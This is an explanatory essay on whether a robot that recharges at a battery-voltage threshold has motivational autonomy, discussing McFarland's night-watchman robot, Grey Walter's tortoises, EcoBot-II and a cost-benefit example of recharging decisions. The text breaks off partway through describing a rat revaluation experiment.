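# Can a robot that only follows battery-threshold routines be motivationally autonomous?

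## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Motivational autonomy is an agent's capacity to have goals of its own and to rank them, rather than carrying out goals that someone else has set. Philosophers usually discuss it as a feature of people. Since at least the 1990s, researchers in robotics, cognitive science and animal behaviour have asked whether a machine could have it too. They often ask about quite simple machines, because every battery-powered robot stops when its battery is flat, so recharging looks like a need.

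Picture a robot that patrols a warehouse at night on a 12-volt battery. Its control program contains two lines:

```
if battery voltage is below 11.5: drive to the charger and charge
otherwise: patrol
```

An observer who knew nothing of the program might think the robot resembles an animal that stops what it is doing to feed. Does the robot have a motive for recharging? If so, does the motive belong to the robot or to the person who set the threshold at 11.5? The two answers can differ because the first depends on how the robot selects its behaviour and the second on where its priorities came from.

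### A rule with a number in it

The two lines form a threshold trigger: a rule that starts a behaviour when a measured quantity crosses a set value. As it stands, this one would work badly. A battery's voltage sags while the motors draw current, recovers when they stop, and jumps as soon as the charger makes contact. A robot that reads 11.49 volts would therefore dock, take a few seconds of charge, read 11.6, drive off on patrol and turn back within metres. Engineers prevent this dithering with hysteresis, which means separate values for switching on and switching off:

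```
if patrolling and voltage is below 11.5: switch to charging
if charging and voltage is above 14.0: switch to patrolling
```

Between the two values, the robot continues what it was doing, which requires one bit of memory to store its mode. At 12.5 volts, one robot may be patrolling while its identical twin is charging, and an observer can't predict which from the voltage alone. So even this machine's behaviour depends on an internal state as well as the voltage reading, which matters if motivation is defined simply as an internal state that determines behaviour.

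The rule is also a contingency routine, a fixed response that runs whenever its triggering condition holds, with no weighing of alternatives. At 11.49 volts the robot leaves for the charger even if a burglar is climbing through the window. At 11.51 volts it sets off for the far end of the building even if the charger is two metres away. It also doesn't charge early before a long night. *Navigating the Mazes of Autonomy and Embodiment in Cognitive Systems* (Vernon, 2013) uses a distinction from physiology that applies here. Homeostasis keeps a quantity near a set point by using negative feedback to correct disturbances after they happen, while allostasis uses prior knowledge to adjust before they happen. The patrol robot has a crude version of homeostasis and no allostasis.

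Whether such a robot has a goal depends on what counts as having one. David McFarland, an Oxford specialist in animal behaviour whose work recurs in this debate, distinguishes three grades of system in his book on animal and robot minds, *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2009). *Guilty Robots* (2009), a blog post about the book, gives his terms. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour, for instance by stopping, once it reaches a certain state. A goal-seeking system works towards a goal without representing it internally, while a goal-directed system uses an internal representation of its goal. The patrol robot is goal-achieving, since it stops charging at 14.0 volts, and its designer plainly built it to seek a charged battery. It is goal-directed only if the stored figure 14.0 counts as a representation of the goal, which is disputed.

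### Staying supplied

Writers on robotics often confuse two further terms, energy autonomy and self-sufficiency. Energy autonomy is the ability to obtain one's own energy without human help. Self-sufficiency is broader, and means staying within survivable limits of energy and other resources over long periods. *Dynamic Power Distribution and Energy Management in a Reconfigurable Multi-Robotic Organism* (2012) uses the two terms interchangeably. In *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, Wawerla (2010) criticizes a related confusion, between self-sufficiency and autonomy. He defines a self-sufficient agent as one that meets its demand for every essential resource at every moment, over an extended period and in a given environment. The environment matters because an agent may be self-sufficient in one place and not in another. Wawerla remarks that a solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer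 is trivially self-sufficient, while a human on Mars without a spacesuit is not self-sufficient at all.

The patrol robot shows why the terms should be kept separate. It docks by itself, so in a modest sense it has energy autonomy. But suppose that at 11.5 volts it has enough charge to travel 200 metres, and its route takes it 300 metres from the charger. It will eventually run out of power in an aisle, so it is not self-sufficient even though it can fetch energy. A larger reserve might not solve the problem, because the robot cannot work while it charges. Pfeifer and Scheier, in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, describe a robot that collects soda cans and spends so long at its charging station that more cans pile up than it can ever clear. They call this an irrecoverable deficit (a deficit is the gap between a need and its satisfaction), and they suggest defining self-sufficiency as the ability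 to avoid such deficits.

Whether a robot counts as autonomous depends partly on how much human help the definition allows. Nobody plugs the patrol robot in, but somebody installed the charger and pays for the electricity. *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (Kelly, Holland and colleagues, 1999), which McFarland co-wrote, took a strict view: with few exceptions, mobile robots were not truly autonomous, because at some point humans had to supply them with energy, information or both. As a remedy, it proposed a robot predator that would live on farmland, catch slugs and ferment their bodies into biogas to run its generator.

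A robot can nonetheless keep itself supplied with energy while deciding almost nothing about what it does. Wawerla's example is the pair of Mars Exploration Rovers, which drew their power from sunlight but moved only when mission control in California told them to. Wawerla thinks autonomy depends more on self-sufficiency than self-sufficiency does on autonomy. Whoever refuels a robot has some control over it, so a highly autonomous robot would have to be self-sufficient first.

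### Autonomous from whom, and for what

The patrol robot counts as autonomous in current engineering usage. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators. A robot can meet this definition wherever its objectives came from. Most of the field also leaves their origin open. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers, of which 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 of those, autonomy meant running without a human operator. Only three used it for the robot's own goal-oriented involvement, and 18 for something that depended on how far humans had settled the robot's behaviour before it was switched on, which is when the programmer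 enters the patrol robot's threshold of 11.5.

Philosophers mean something more demanding by "autonomy" than roboticists do. According to Haselager's *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, roboticists came to use the word for performing tasks independently, while philosophers use it for the capacity to choose one's own goals. The paper adds that this mismatch keeps the two groups from having a straightforward debate.

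In a 1994 passage that Wawerla quotes, McFarland says that an autonomous agent needs some motivation and some cognition, organised so that an outsider "cannot obtain sufficient knowledge to control" it. Pfeifer and Scheier develop this idea into a rough measure, in which an agent becomes less autonomous relative to another as the other learns more about its internal state. They conclude that a robot that learns is potentially more autonomous than a preprogrammed one, because it acquires a history that nobody else can fully access. The patrol robot does very badly on both standards, since anyone who has read its rule and can see its voltmeter and mode knows when it will leave its post, and a burglar who could drain its battery to 11.4 volts could make it leave.

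Energy, motivational and mental autonomy are the kinds that matter most for the patrol robot. Vernon includes all three in a list of nineteen collected from the literature, and credits the motivational and mental kinds to a 2009 paper by the cognitive scientists Tom Ziemke and Robert Lowe. The division fits McFarland's thinking, since his test requires motivation and cognition but does not cover the energy supply. Researchers have mostly studied the kinds separately. *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* (Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues, 2010) notes that earlier work had dealt with either energy or motivation, and simulates a robot in which the two depend on each other.

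McFarland illustrates the step up to mental autonomy with a sheepdog robot, in a book extract published on OUPblog. The robot rounds up sheep without minute-to-minute guidance, and its overriding priority is to keep the flock together. A shepherd who wants to leave a lame sheep behind tells it to speed up. A basic robot cannot comply, because it is an automaton and "can do no other". McFarland then imagines a cleverer robot that hesitates, speeds up and leaves the lame sheep, as if it had realised what the shepherd wanted. He asks whether it really did, and notes that with a robot one can at least ask the designer.

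The most useful distinctions for the patrol robot come from Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist at Italy's National Research Council. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relation, so simply calling an agent autonomous is incomplete. His later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), specifies the relation: X is autonomous from Y, with regard to a given goal, in a given context. Y may be another agent or the environment with its stimuli. The patrol robot is autonomous from the night-shift supervisor in getting to the charger, but it depends on the electricity company for its energy and on its programmer for whether charging should come before patrolling.

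Castelfranchi also separates executive autonomy, which is freedom in how to reach a goal that someone else has set, from motivational autonomy, which he regards as the complete form and which requires that the agent have goals of its own. It is easy to give the patrol robot a lot of executive autonomy. With a map, a route planner and a choice of two chargers, it can head for the nearest free charger, go round by the loading bay when a door is locked, and slow down to save charge. The supervisor has no part in these choices and could not predict most of them. But the ranking of the robot's goals stays the same. Below 11.5 volts, charging takes priority over patrolling, and the robot cannot reverse that order, suspend it for one night or add a third goal.

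On this view, an agent can work for someone else and still be motivationally autonomous. A night watchman takes on the employer's goal of a safe warehouse. Castelfranchi calls this adoption, which happens when one agent believes that another has a certain goal and comes to have the same goal because of that belief. The adopter needs some motive for going along, so it can refuse. The patrol robot has no beliefs about its owner and no motive that could lead it to refuse. Its priorities fit better under what Castelfranchi calls inborn or given goals, which include motives engineered by a designer, goals written in by an outsider, and goals that evolution has given to animals.

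### Two arguments against the patrol robot

People who deny that the patrol robot is motivationally autonomous may be making either of two arguments. One, the mechanism argument, is about what happens inside the robot when the battery voltage falls. It relies on a strict sense of "motivation", favoured by McFarland, that includes evaluating consequences.

1. An agent is motivated to do something only if it evaluates the consequences of doing it, and the evaluation helps to determine what it does.
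2. When the voltage drops below 11.5, the program starts the drive to the charger without evaluating anything.
3. So the robot has no motivation to recharge, and a robot that runs entirely on such triggers has no motivational autonomy.

An experiment can test the second premise. The experimenter cuts the power to the charger, lets the robot discover that docking no longer raises its voltage, and observes what it does the next time its battery is low. This is a revaluation test, which changes what an action leads to and checks whether the agent then chooses differently, without any retraining or reprogramming. The patrol robot will still drive to the unpowered charger every time its battery is low.

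The origin argument ignores the inner workings and looks at the robot's history.

1. A priority is an agent's own only if another agent did not install it ready-made.
2. A programmer installed the patrol robot's priorities.
3. So the priorities are the programmer's, and a robot that acts on them is not motivationally autonomous, however it goes about choosing.

Hakli and Mäkelä defend a version of this in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They start from the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history, and they argue that a robot could have every capacity we usually require of a moral agent and still lack autonomy, because it is a product of engineering. *AGI Needs Hunger*, a recent position paper, makes a related complaint. It holds that current AI systems are unmotivated, partly because they optimise objectives specified from outside. Its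 other reason, that they are under no internal pressure to persist, concerns how they work and would need a separate defence.

Either argument can apply to a robot when the other does not. In an example from *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), the designer programs a robot with a social need, an energy need and a "mission" that the user fills in later, and gives each a utility scale. Suppose a patrol robot used scales like these to compare the probable results of leaving for the charger now and of staying ten more minutes to watch the window. It would be evaluating consequences, so the mechanism argument would not apply to it, but the origin argument would, because the designer chose the scales.

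For the opposite case, suppose that nobody wrote the two-line rule. Robots with randomly altered control programs roamed a site for many generations. Those whose batteries ran flat left no copies of their programs, and the surviving program happens to switch to charging at 11.5 volts. No programmer installed that priority, though one could argue that whoever set up the site did. The robot still only reacts to a voltage reading, and it would still drive to a dead charger.

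Both arguments rule out motivational autonomy for the original patrol robot, but an engineer could address only one of them. Better software could replace the trigger with an evaluation of consequences, but the robot would still have a programmer in its history, because someone would have to write that software too.

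## Grey Walter's tortoises and EcoBot-II: machines governed by their energy level

In December 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press Elmer and Elsie, two small wheeled robots he called tortoises. They had no program, and no part of them measured the battery. Walter intended them to go to a charger when the battery ran low, because the falling charge changed how they responded to light. EcoBot-II, which another Bristol group described in 2006, runs on dead flies. Unlike the tortoises, it has energy thresholds, which determine when it does anything at all.

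### The lamp in the hutch

Walter suspected that the brain owes its powers less to the number of its cells than to the richness of the connections between them, so he built the tortoises from as few parts as he could. Each had a photoelectric cell that faced the way the front wheel pointed, a driving motor, a steering motor, and a contact that closed when the shell bumped into something. Two valves (vacuum tubes that amplify weak signals) worked two relays, or switches, and the relays set the speeds of the motors. Margaret Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, reduces the response to light to three rules:

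| Light at the photocell | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Half speed | Full speed | Loops around the room, scanning |
| Moderate | Full speed | Off | Heads for the light |
| Strong | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |

A tortoise therefore approaches a lamp and swerves off when it gets close. Its valves amplify the signal from the light in two stages, one after the other. A moderate light needs both stages to switch one relay. A strong light can switch the other relay after only one stage, which restarts the steering motor and makes the tortoise swerve.

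The recharging scheme relied on a low battery to stop the tortoise swerving away from bright light. Owen Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), pieced the scheme together from Walter's papers. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a full battery would veer away from the lamp and go on exploring. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less, so the lamp would no longer repel the tortoise, which would run right up to it and into the hutch. The charger would immobilise the tortoise until its battery was full. Then the lamp would repel it again and it would leave.

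A simplified model shows what this asked of the circuit. Suppose the relay switches when the amplification, *g*, multiplied by the brightness at the photocell, exceeds a fixed value, θ. Brightness falls with the square of the distance, so for a lamp of strength *S* the tortoise turns away at a distance

*d* = √(*gS*/θ)

If a freshly charged tortoise turns away 60 centimetres from the lamp, halving the amplification lets it come within about 42 centimetres, and quartering it within 30. For the tortoise to reach charger contacts 20 centimetres from the lamp, the amplification would have to fall to a ninth of its original value while the battery could still drive the motors. The signal from moderate light also passes through both valves, so the loss of amplification that lets the tortoise enter the hutch should also make the hutch harder to detect from across the room.

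Unlike the patrol robot, the tortoise has no single voltage at which it goes home. Its trigger is a threshold of light, and the battery only alters how high that threshold is. With a dim lamp in the hutch it would go in early, and with a very bright one it might never go in. Its behaviour depends on both its energy deficit and a cue, meaning a sign in the surroundings that the need could be met.

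### Whether the tortoises ever recharged

Publicity at the time presented the recharging as fact. The narrator of a 1950 BBC newsreel said that when Elsie's batteries begin to fail, she "automatically runs home to her kennel for charging up". Holland analysed the film and concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for that shot so that Elsie would travel in a straight line. He found no record of the whole cycle of approach, charging and departure ever fully succeeding.

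Walter conceded in his 1953 book *The Living Brain* that most of the tortoises, if left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside" after using up their energy looking for lights or struggling with obstacles and one another. Holland calls Elmer and Elsie "rather unreliable" in the University of the West of England's *Grey Walter Online Archive*. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and although the replacement hutch also had a lamp, nobody ever fitted a new charger.

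Time-exposure photographs show Elsie finding its way into the hutch. They are good evidence that a tortoise could home in on the lamp, but not that a low battery was the reason, since a tortoise heads for any moderate light. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a web page about the circuits, reports that nobody observed the low-battery effect in a restored tortoise and that the replicas have not produced it either. It suggests that the scheme might only need fine adjustment of the relay contacts and the right level of room light. That may be so, but no one is known to have demonstrated the recharging that the design allowed for. Accounts for general readers, including an article in Nautilus and Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, still describe recharging as routine.

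There is also some doubt about why it would work. In Walter's explanation, a low battery changes the tortoise's response to the lamp. In a 1951 article, partly reprinted on the 2015 page, K. H. Fletcher suggested instead that a weak battery may be unable to run the steering motor, so the tortoise fails to turn away. The relays may still respond to the lamp just as before. An observer would see the same straight run into the hutch either way, but only Walter's explanation resembles a change of motivation, even in the loose sense of an internal state that determines behaviour.

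### Whether a tortoise chose anything

Walter fixed the connections, which also fixed an order of precedence. While the shell pressed against an obstacle, the valves passed signals back and forth and the photocell had no effect. A tortoise with a minute of charge left would keep butting a chair leg even with the hutch lamp in full view. Its attraction to light also depended on the wiring. Walter (1953) notes in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to his book, that a builder could reverse the effect of light by inverting the photocell's connections. Only the light, the contact with obstacles and the strength of the amplification varied from moment to moment.

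Walter thought this was enough for a kind of choice. When he placed a tortoise at equal distances from two equal lights, its rotating photocell detected one light before the other, so the tortoise set off towards one of them instead of getting stuck between them, as one might expect a mere mechanism to do. In operating notes that Holland prints in full, Walter concluded that choice requires no mysterious power, "only an ability to change a point of view".

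The demonstration shows that a deterministic machine need not get stuck between two equal options. It is weaker evidence that the tortoise chooses, because it never compares the two lights. The scan stops at whichever light the photocell detects first, and at that moment the other light has no effect on the motors.

The second hutch was in effect an accidental revaluation test. It had a lamp like the first one but no charger, so going in no longer charged the battery. The tortoise could not detect the difference, and Walter acknowledged in his notes that this model could not learn from experience. If the low-battery effect worked at all, it would have led a tortoise with a low battery into the second hutch as readily as the first. The mechanism argument therefore applies to the tortoise as well as the patrol robot, even though the tortoise does not use a battery threshold.

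The origin argument is harder to apply to the tortoise, because nobody chose a voltage at which it should recharge. Holland calls the fading amplification a quirk of the circuitry, while Tucker (2014), in *Models of robotic feeding, choice, and the survival mechanism*, writes that Walter included such features on purpose. Even if Holland is right, Walter used the quirk by placing a lamp beside a charger. Without that lamp, a weak battery would have led the tortoise towards bright lights whether or not they were near a charger. A designer can therefore be responsible for a priority without specifying it, so the lack of a programmed threshold does not make the priority the tortoise's own.

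### Eight flies and a bank of capacitors

The tortoises would have run on mains electricity if they had recharged. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, which was designed to run on raw food. It is a styrene disc about the size of a dinner plate, with eight microbial fuel cells around its rim. In each cell, bacteria from sewage sludge digest a dead fly, releasing electrons and hydrogen ions. The electrons flow through the robot's circuit to an electrode open to the air. The hydrogen ions cross a membrane to the same electrode, where they combine with the electrons and oxygen to form water. Earlier robots with such cells had used refined sugar and chemicals that ran out, neither of which EcoBot-II needed.

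A single cell gives about 20 microwatts, which is far too little to drive the wheels continuously. The robot therefore works in bursts:

1. The cells charge a bank of capacitors while the robot stands still.
2. When the stored energy reaches an upper threshold, the circuit releases it to two light sensors, two motors, a temperature sensor and a radio.
3. The robot rolls about two centimetres towards a lamp, measures the temperature and transmits the reading.
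4. When the stored energy falls to a lower threshold, everything stops and the capacitors begin to fill again.

The pair of thresholds gives EcoBot-II the same hysteresis as the improved patrol robot. But while a low battery makes the patrol robot switch from its current activity to recharging, EcoBot-II becomes inactive when its energy is low and waits for the bacteria to produce more.

Melhuish and colleagues report that EcoBot-II kept this up for 12 days, moving and transmitting about every 14 minutes. Their detailed results suggest a slower pace over the long trials. The average run covered two metres in 11 days, with 150 moves, or about one every hour and three-quarters. The 14-minute figure is closer to the short trials, in which a freshly fed robot made 42 moves in just over six hours while travelling to a finish line 50 centimetres away. Eight flies contained about 700 joules, from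 which the robot got 9.5 joules of work, roughly enough to lift one kilogram by a metre.

The researchers put a fly in each of EcoBot-II's cells at the start of a long run, moistened the electrodes with artificial seawater once a day (typically for the first five days), and added rainwater to replace what the cells lost. EcoBot-II had only partial energy autonomy, since it could turn food into work unaided but depended on a person to supply the food.

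EcoBot-II's builders fixed the two energy thresholds, the actions in each burst, and the wiring that turned the robot towards light. The stored energy, the time the capacitors took to fill, and the direction of the lamp varied, but the robot had no choices to make. For example, it could not save energy by sending a reading without moving, or skip a burst to store energy for a longer one later.

A choice would not have helped EcoBot-II stay supplied either. The halogen lamp it moved towards, six metres away in the long trials, had nothing to do with food, so rewiring the robot to move away from the lamp would have left its bacteria no worse off. A tortoise that reached a working charger would have replenished its energy by moving, whereas EcoBot-II used energy when it moved but could not get another fly by going anywhere.

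### What EcoBot-II's makers claimed

Energetic autonomy, as Melhuish and colleagues use the term, is close to self-sufficiency because it requires a robot to avoid irrecoverable deficits over long periods. They give Spirit, one of the two Mars rovers Wawerla discusses, as an example of a robot that already met their conditions, but Spirit moved only on command.

They were more careful about their own robot. They said that EcoBot-II did not yet catch its food or remove its waste, and left both for the next phase of research. The year before, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues (2005), in *Artificial symbiosis*, had credited it with only "some partial form of energetic autonomy". The firmest claim is in *EcoBot-II*, where Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues call it the first robot to use unrefined food and oxygen from free air and to show four types of behaviour, apparently sensing, information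 processing, communication and movement. However, these are all parts of one cycle, so showing all four does not mean the robot ever had to rank one above another.

EcoBot-II waits because it lacks the energy to move, so its waiting is not a decision. Melhuish and colleagues nevertheless use the language of choice to describe waiting, which they named "pulsed behaviour". They call doing nothing an important option, because a robot that passes up small actions now can save enough energy for a more demanding one later. That would be a real decision for a robot with several possible actions. They had such robots in mind for the future, and mention one that might interrupt its mission to take advantage of a fallen apple. The University of the West of England's project page, *Energy Autonomy*, likewise predicted that searching for food and waiting for energy would change how engineers design action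 selection.

Melhuish told the environmental news service edie that the laboratory wanted robots that were "self-sufficient in terms of decision making and energy". These are separate goals, and the laboratory's next robot, EcoBot-III (2010), made most of its visible progress on energy. It carried 48 fuel cells in two tiers, according to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*. It had an artificial digestive system, and Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, in *EcoBot-III*, describe it as designed to collect food and water from its environment. Edwards (2010) reported that it was the first biomass-powered robot to operate without assistance for several days. Ieropoulos told Scientific American that it gathered its food and water, got rid of its own waste, and in between "performs the task we design it to do".

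EcoBot-III thus took over two jobs that people had done for EcoBot-II or left undone, but its designers still set its task. Better fuel cells could extend its life from days to years without giving it a second goal or a way to rank that goal against the first. Energy and motivation can still interact, as in the simulated robot of Lowe and colleagues, which has a fuel-cell metabolism and an evolved controller. But an agent can have energy autonomy without motivational autonomy, or the reverse. For example, a hospital patient fed through a tube obtains none of her own energy but may have firm views about what she wants to do when she gets out.

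## McFarland's night-watchman robot: the argument that a voltage trigger is only a contingency

In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (first published in 2008), David McFarland imagines a night-watchman robot that, unlike EcoBot-II, has to decide how to use its energy. The robot identifies intruders, calls for help when necessary, and must finish each night with enough energy to carry on the next. Every minute of watching uses charge it may need to call for help or reach a charger, so it must keep to an energy budget.

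McFarland improves the night-watchman robot in stages, working towards a machine that people could hold accountable for its actions. He places his robots in a market economy, where nobody would buy a guard that cost more than it saved, and he thinks animals have to use their resources just as carefully. He uses this cost-benefit reasoning to explain how a successful robot or animal balances its decisions. He also borrows equipment from animals, and would rather give a robot guard dog a squirter modelled on the skunk's than a Taser.

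An engineer could run the night watchman on the patrol robot's rule, and real robots use similar rules. *Mining Energy-Related Practices in Robotics Software* (2021) describes a program in which a battery monitor returns "invalid" when the charge falls below a threshold. The program then enters a RECHARGE state, which takes the robot to its docking station. Other developers in the study used a threshold to land a drone or lower the quality of a robot's camera images. According to the mechanism argument, such a rule is only a contingency routine, so it cannot give the night watchman a motive of the right sort, however well the engineer chose the threshold.

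### Two definitions of motivation

In 1991 McFarland defined motivation separately for automata and for autonomous agents. In an automaton, whether animal or machine, motivation is the part of its total state that determines its behaviour. An autonomous agent has some control over itself, and its motivational state includes a cognitive evaluation of the likely consequences of its possible actions. McFarland adds that this evaluation implies optimisation, so the agent needs a criterion for ranking expected outcomes.

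By the definition for automata, the patrol robot does have motivation. Its voltage reading and the bit that stores its mode determine what it does, so together they are its motivational state. Anyone who relies on McFarland therefore cannot conclude that the robot has no motivation at all, as the mechanism argument did in its original form. The argument has to be more modest:

1. An agent is motivationally autonomous in a decision only if it evaluates the likely consequences of its options, and the evaluation helps to determine what it does.
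2. A voltage trigger sends the robot to its charger whatever the consequences of leaving or staying.
3. So a robot that recharges on a voltage trigger is not motivationally autonomous in deciding when to recharge.

McFarland's definition supports the first premise. The second is about the patrol robot's program, and anyone can check it by reading the two lines. The conclusion covers only the decision to recharge, which fits McFarland's advice to designers. He wrote that they must compromise between rules and cognition in decision-making, and that a robot might rely on rules in some situations and planning in others.

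McFarland's three grades of goal system show how much a robot can do without evaluating anything. A goal-seeking night watchman could reach its charger from anywhere in the building by steering towards an infrared beacon on the charger and correcting its course whenever the signal weakened. Only a goal-directed one would choose its actions using a stored description of the result, such as a full battery by two in the morning.

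Some useful behaviour needs no goal system. The blog post *Guilty Robots* quotes McFarland on stigmergy, in which the changes an agent has made to its surroundings directly produce what it does next. A night-watchman robot that chalked every door it checked, and turned away from chalked doors, could cover a whole building without a floor plan or a record of its progress.

The patrol robot's program contains the figure 14.0, the voltage at which the robot stops charging, but McFarland requires more than a stored figure for a goal to be explicitly represented. The representation must have a physical bearer and an identifiable user, and it must be more than part of a procedure. *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995), which McFarland wrote with Peter Lanz, similarly distinguishes information, which exists whether or not anything uses it, from representation, which requires a system that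 accesses and uses it. The figure 14.0 has a bearer, a location in the robot's memory, but only the instruction that ends charging reads it, so it seems to be just part of that procedure. A planning robot could use the same figure to choose between chargers, work out how long to stay, and decide whether to top up before a long night. One could argue that a single instruction is a very simple user, and it is hard to say how complex a user must be.

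Lanz and McFarland also point out that a goal may look different to the agent, its designer and a naive observer. The designer of the patrol robot wants a guarded warehouse, while an observer may think the robot is hungry. Observers can easily mistake a fixed rule for a goal, because the two can produce the same behaviour as long as conditions stay normal. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay, describes a robot that destroys whatever looks blue on its camera. Anyone who watched it would think its goal was to reduce the amount of blue in the world. The essay then supposes that the robot has a module of human-level intelligence that can learn about the robot only by observing its actions, not by reading its program. This module could easily make the same mistake.

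### An intruder at 11.5 volts

Suppose someone appears at a warehouse window just as the robot's battery reaches 11.5 volts. The patrol robot leaves for its charger. A second robot, the weighing robot, compares the downside of leaving with the risk of running flat. The numbers that follow are invented.

- If the figure is a burglar, ten more minutes of filming will save the owner £5,000. If it is anyone else, they will save nothing.
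- On a quiet night, ten more minutes of patrolling are worth £20.
- If the robot runs flat away from its charger, the owner loses £2,000, because a technician has to come out and nothing guards the building until then.
- Staying out for ten more minutes adds 1 per cent to the chance of running flat at 11.5 volts, 5 per cent at 11.3 volts and 50 per cent at 10.9 volts.

Call the expected value of ten more minutes *B*, the added risk of running flat *r*, and the cost of running flat *C*. The weighing robot stays as long as

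*B* > *r* × *C*

If its camera software estimates a 20 per cent chance that the figure is a burglar, *B* is 20 per cent of £5,000, or £1,000. At 11.5 volts, the expected cost of staying is 1 per cent of £2,000, or £20, so the robot stays. It repeats the calculation as the battery drains and leaves when the voltage drops below 10.9, where that cost equals *B*.

| What the robot detects | Value of ten more minutes | Added risk at which the sides are equal | Voltage at which it leaves |
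|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | £20 | 1% | 11.5 |
| A figure, 2% likely to be a burglar | £100 | 5% | 11.3 |
| A figure, 20% likely to be a burglar | £1,000 | 50% | 10.9 |

McFarland sorts the consequences of a robot's behaviour into those that alter the robot, those that alter its surroundings, and those that are irrelevant. The weighing robot combines the first two kinds in one calculation, since it predicts what will happen to both its battery and the warehouse. The patrol robot measures its battery but does not make any predictions.

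Calling for help would change the calculation again. If a guard were already on the stairs, ten more minutes of filming might save only £60. The robot would then accept an added risk of 3 per cent, and would leave when its battery was between 11.5 and 11.3 volts.

On a quiet night, the patrol robot and the weighing robot both leave to recharge at 11.5 volts. An engineer could have calculated that threshold for a typical night and written it into the patrol robot's program, and in some conditions a fixed threshold is the best policy available. In that case the engineer, not the robot, evaluated the consequences of recharging at 11.5 volts months earlier, and the robot cannot redo the calculation when a burglar turns up.

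### Neurons have thresholds too

The obvious objection to the mechanism argument is that the weighing robot also relies on a threshold. It leaves when the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits, and its processor makes that comparison using transistors that switch when a voltage passes a set level. A human night watchman's decision to leave the window and eat his sandwiches also involves an enormous number of threshold crossings, because a neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a critical level. If a threshold crossing proves that nobody evaluated anything, the mechanism argument also implies that the man has no motives.

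Theories of motivation can include thresholds. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) planned to study motives by designing a robot nursemaid. Their theory has a variable threshold, so a minor need does not have to interrupt an urgent job. It would be odd to dismiss such a mechanism as a contingency routine just because it contains a threshold.

A defender of the mechanism argument can accept all this, because the argument depends only on the claim that the robot's switching point stays the same when the expected consequences change. In the example, the weighing robot's switching point drops from 11.5 volts to 10.9 as the stakes rise. Each transistor's switching level stays the same, but none of these levels is the voltage at which the robot goes to recharge. Likewise, the man at the window may put off his sandwiches for an hour if he sees a torch in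 the yard, although his neurons fire at much the same level as before.

This reply looks for evaluation in how the whole agent's behaviour depends on what it expects. The physiologist Denis Noble took a related view of intentions in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers. He argued against regarding intentions as causes of neural events. If he is right, finding no intention in a single neuron is no evidence that the person lacks one.

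### Switching points that move

A moving switching point is not enough to count as evaluation, because the change has to come from expected consequences. Walter intended the tortoise's response to light to change as its battery ran down, but nothing in the tortoise predicted what would happen if it went into the hutch. Some practical robot designs are harder to classify than the tortoise.

*Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (2011) sets out voltage rules for small robots that work in groups. Below 3.05 volts, a robot stops and goes on standby. Below 3.2 volts, it looks for a docking station regardless of its current task. Between 3.2 and 3.7 volts, the search for energy and the robot's current activity each have a priority, and the search's priority rises as the voltage falls. A robot with an important task can therefore keep working at a voltage where an idle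 robot would go to the dock.

Below 3.2 volts, this rule is the same as the patrol robot's. In the range above that, whether the robot evaluates consequences depends on how a task gets its priority. The robot does so if it sets the priority by predicting what would happen if it abandoned the task. If a designer instead gives every task a fixed number, the robot will stick with a high-ranking task even on a day when nothing depends on it, because the switching point depends on that number.

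Fleet software can use a prediction to decide when a robot switches to recharging. A contributor to the Open Robotics forum, answering the question *How does the automatic go to battery task work?*, explains that the program regularly estimates how much charge an idle robot would use to return to its charger immediately. If the trip would leave the battery too close to a set threshold, the program sends the robot back. A robot at the far end of the building therefore leaves with more charge than one beside the charger. This method would have kept the patrol robot from running out of power in an aisle. Before assigning a job, the program also estimates how much charge the robot would have afterwards. If that would be too little, the program checks whether the robot could do the job after recharging, and if so schedules a recharge first.

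In the calculation that the answer describes, this software predicts only one consequence, the charge left in the battery, and that prediction changes what the robot does. The estimate is the same whether the job is urgent or could wait until morning, so the program checks whether the robot can do the job but does not weigh the effects of a delay. McFarland's definition of motivation in autonomous agents does not specify how many kinds of consequence an agent must evaluate. It seems reasonable to treat evaluation as a matter of degree, and to say that the fleet robot does some and the patrol robot does none.

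A look-up robot is a harder case for the reply. Suppose a programmer copies the last column of the table into the patrol robot's program, so that it leaves at 11.5, 11.3 or 10.9 volts depending on what its camera detects. It now switches at the same voltages as the weighing robot in those three situations, but it only looks up the answer. McFarland similarly contrasts two views of how animals compromise among competing demands. On one view, the animal combines its feelings of pleasure and displeasure and acts to get the best balance, so the quantity it maximises is explicit. On the other, the animal is an automaton whose automatic adjustments produce a good compromise, and the quantity is only implicit. The look-up robot fits the automaton view. An experimenter who wants to tell the two robots apart by their behaviour must create a situation that the programmer did not put in the table.

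### The revaluation test

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it. But pressing may also have become an automatic response to the sight of the lever. In both cases the rat presses and eats, so the experimenters change the value of the food:

1. They train the rat to press the lever for a particular food.
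2. Away from the lever, they let the rat eat the food and then make it ill, so that it develops an aversion.
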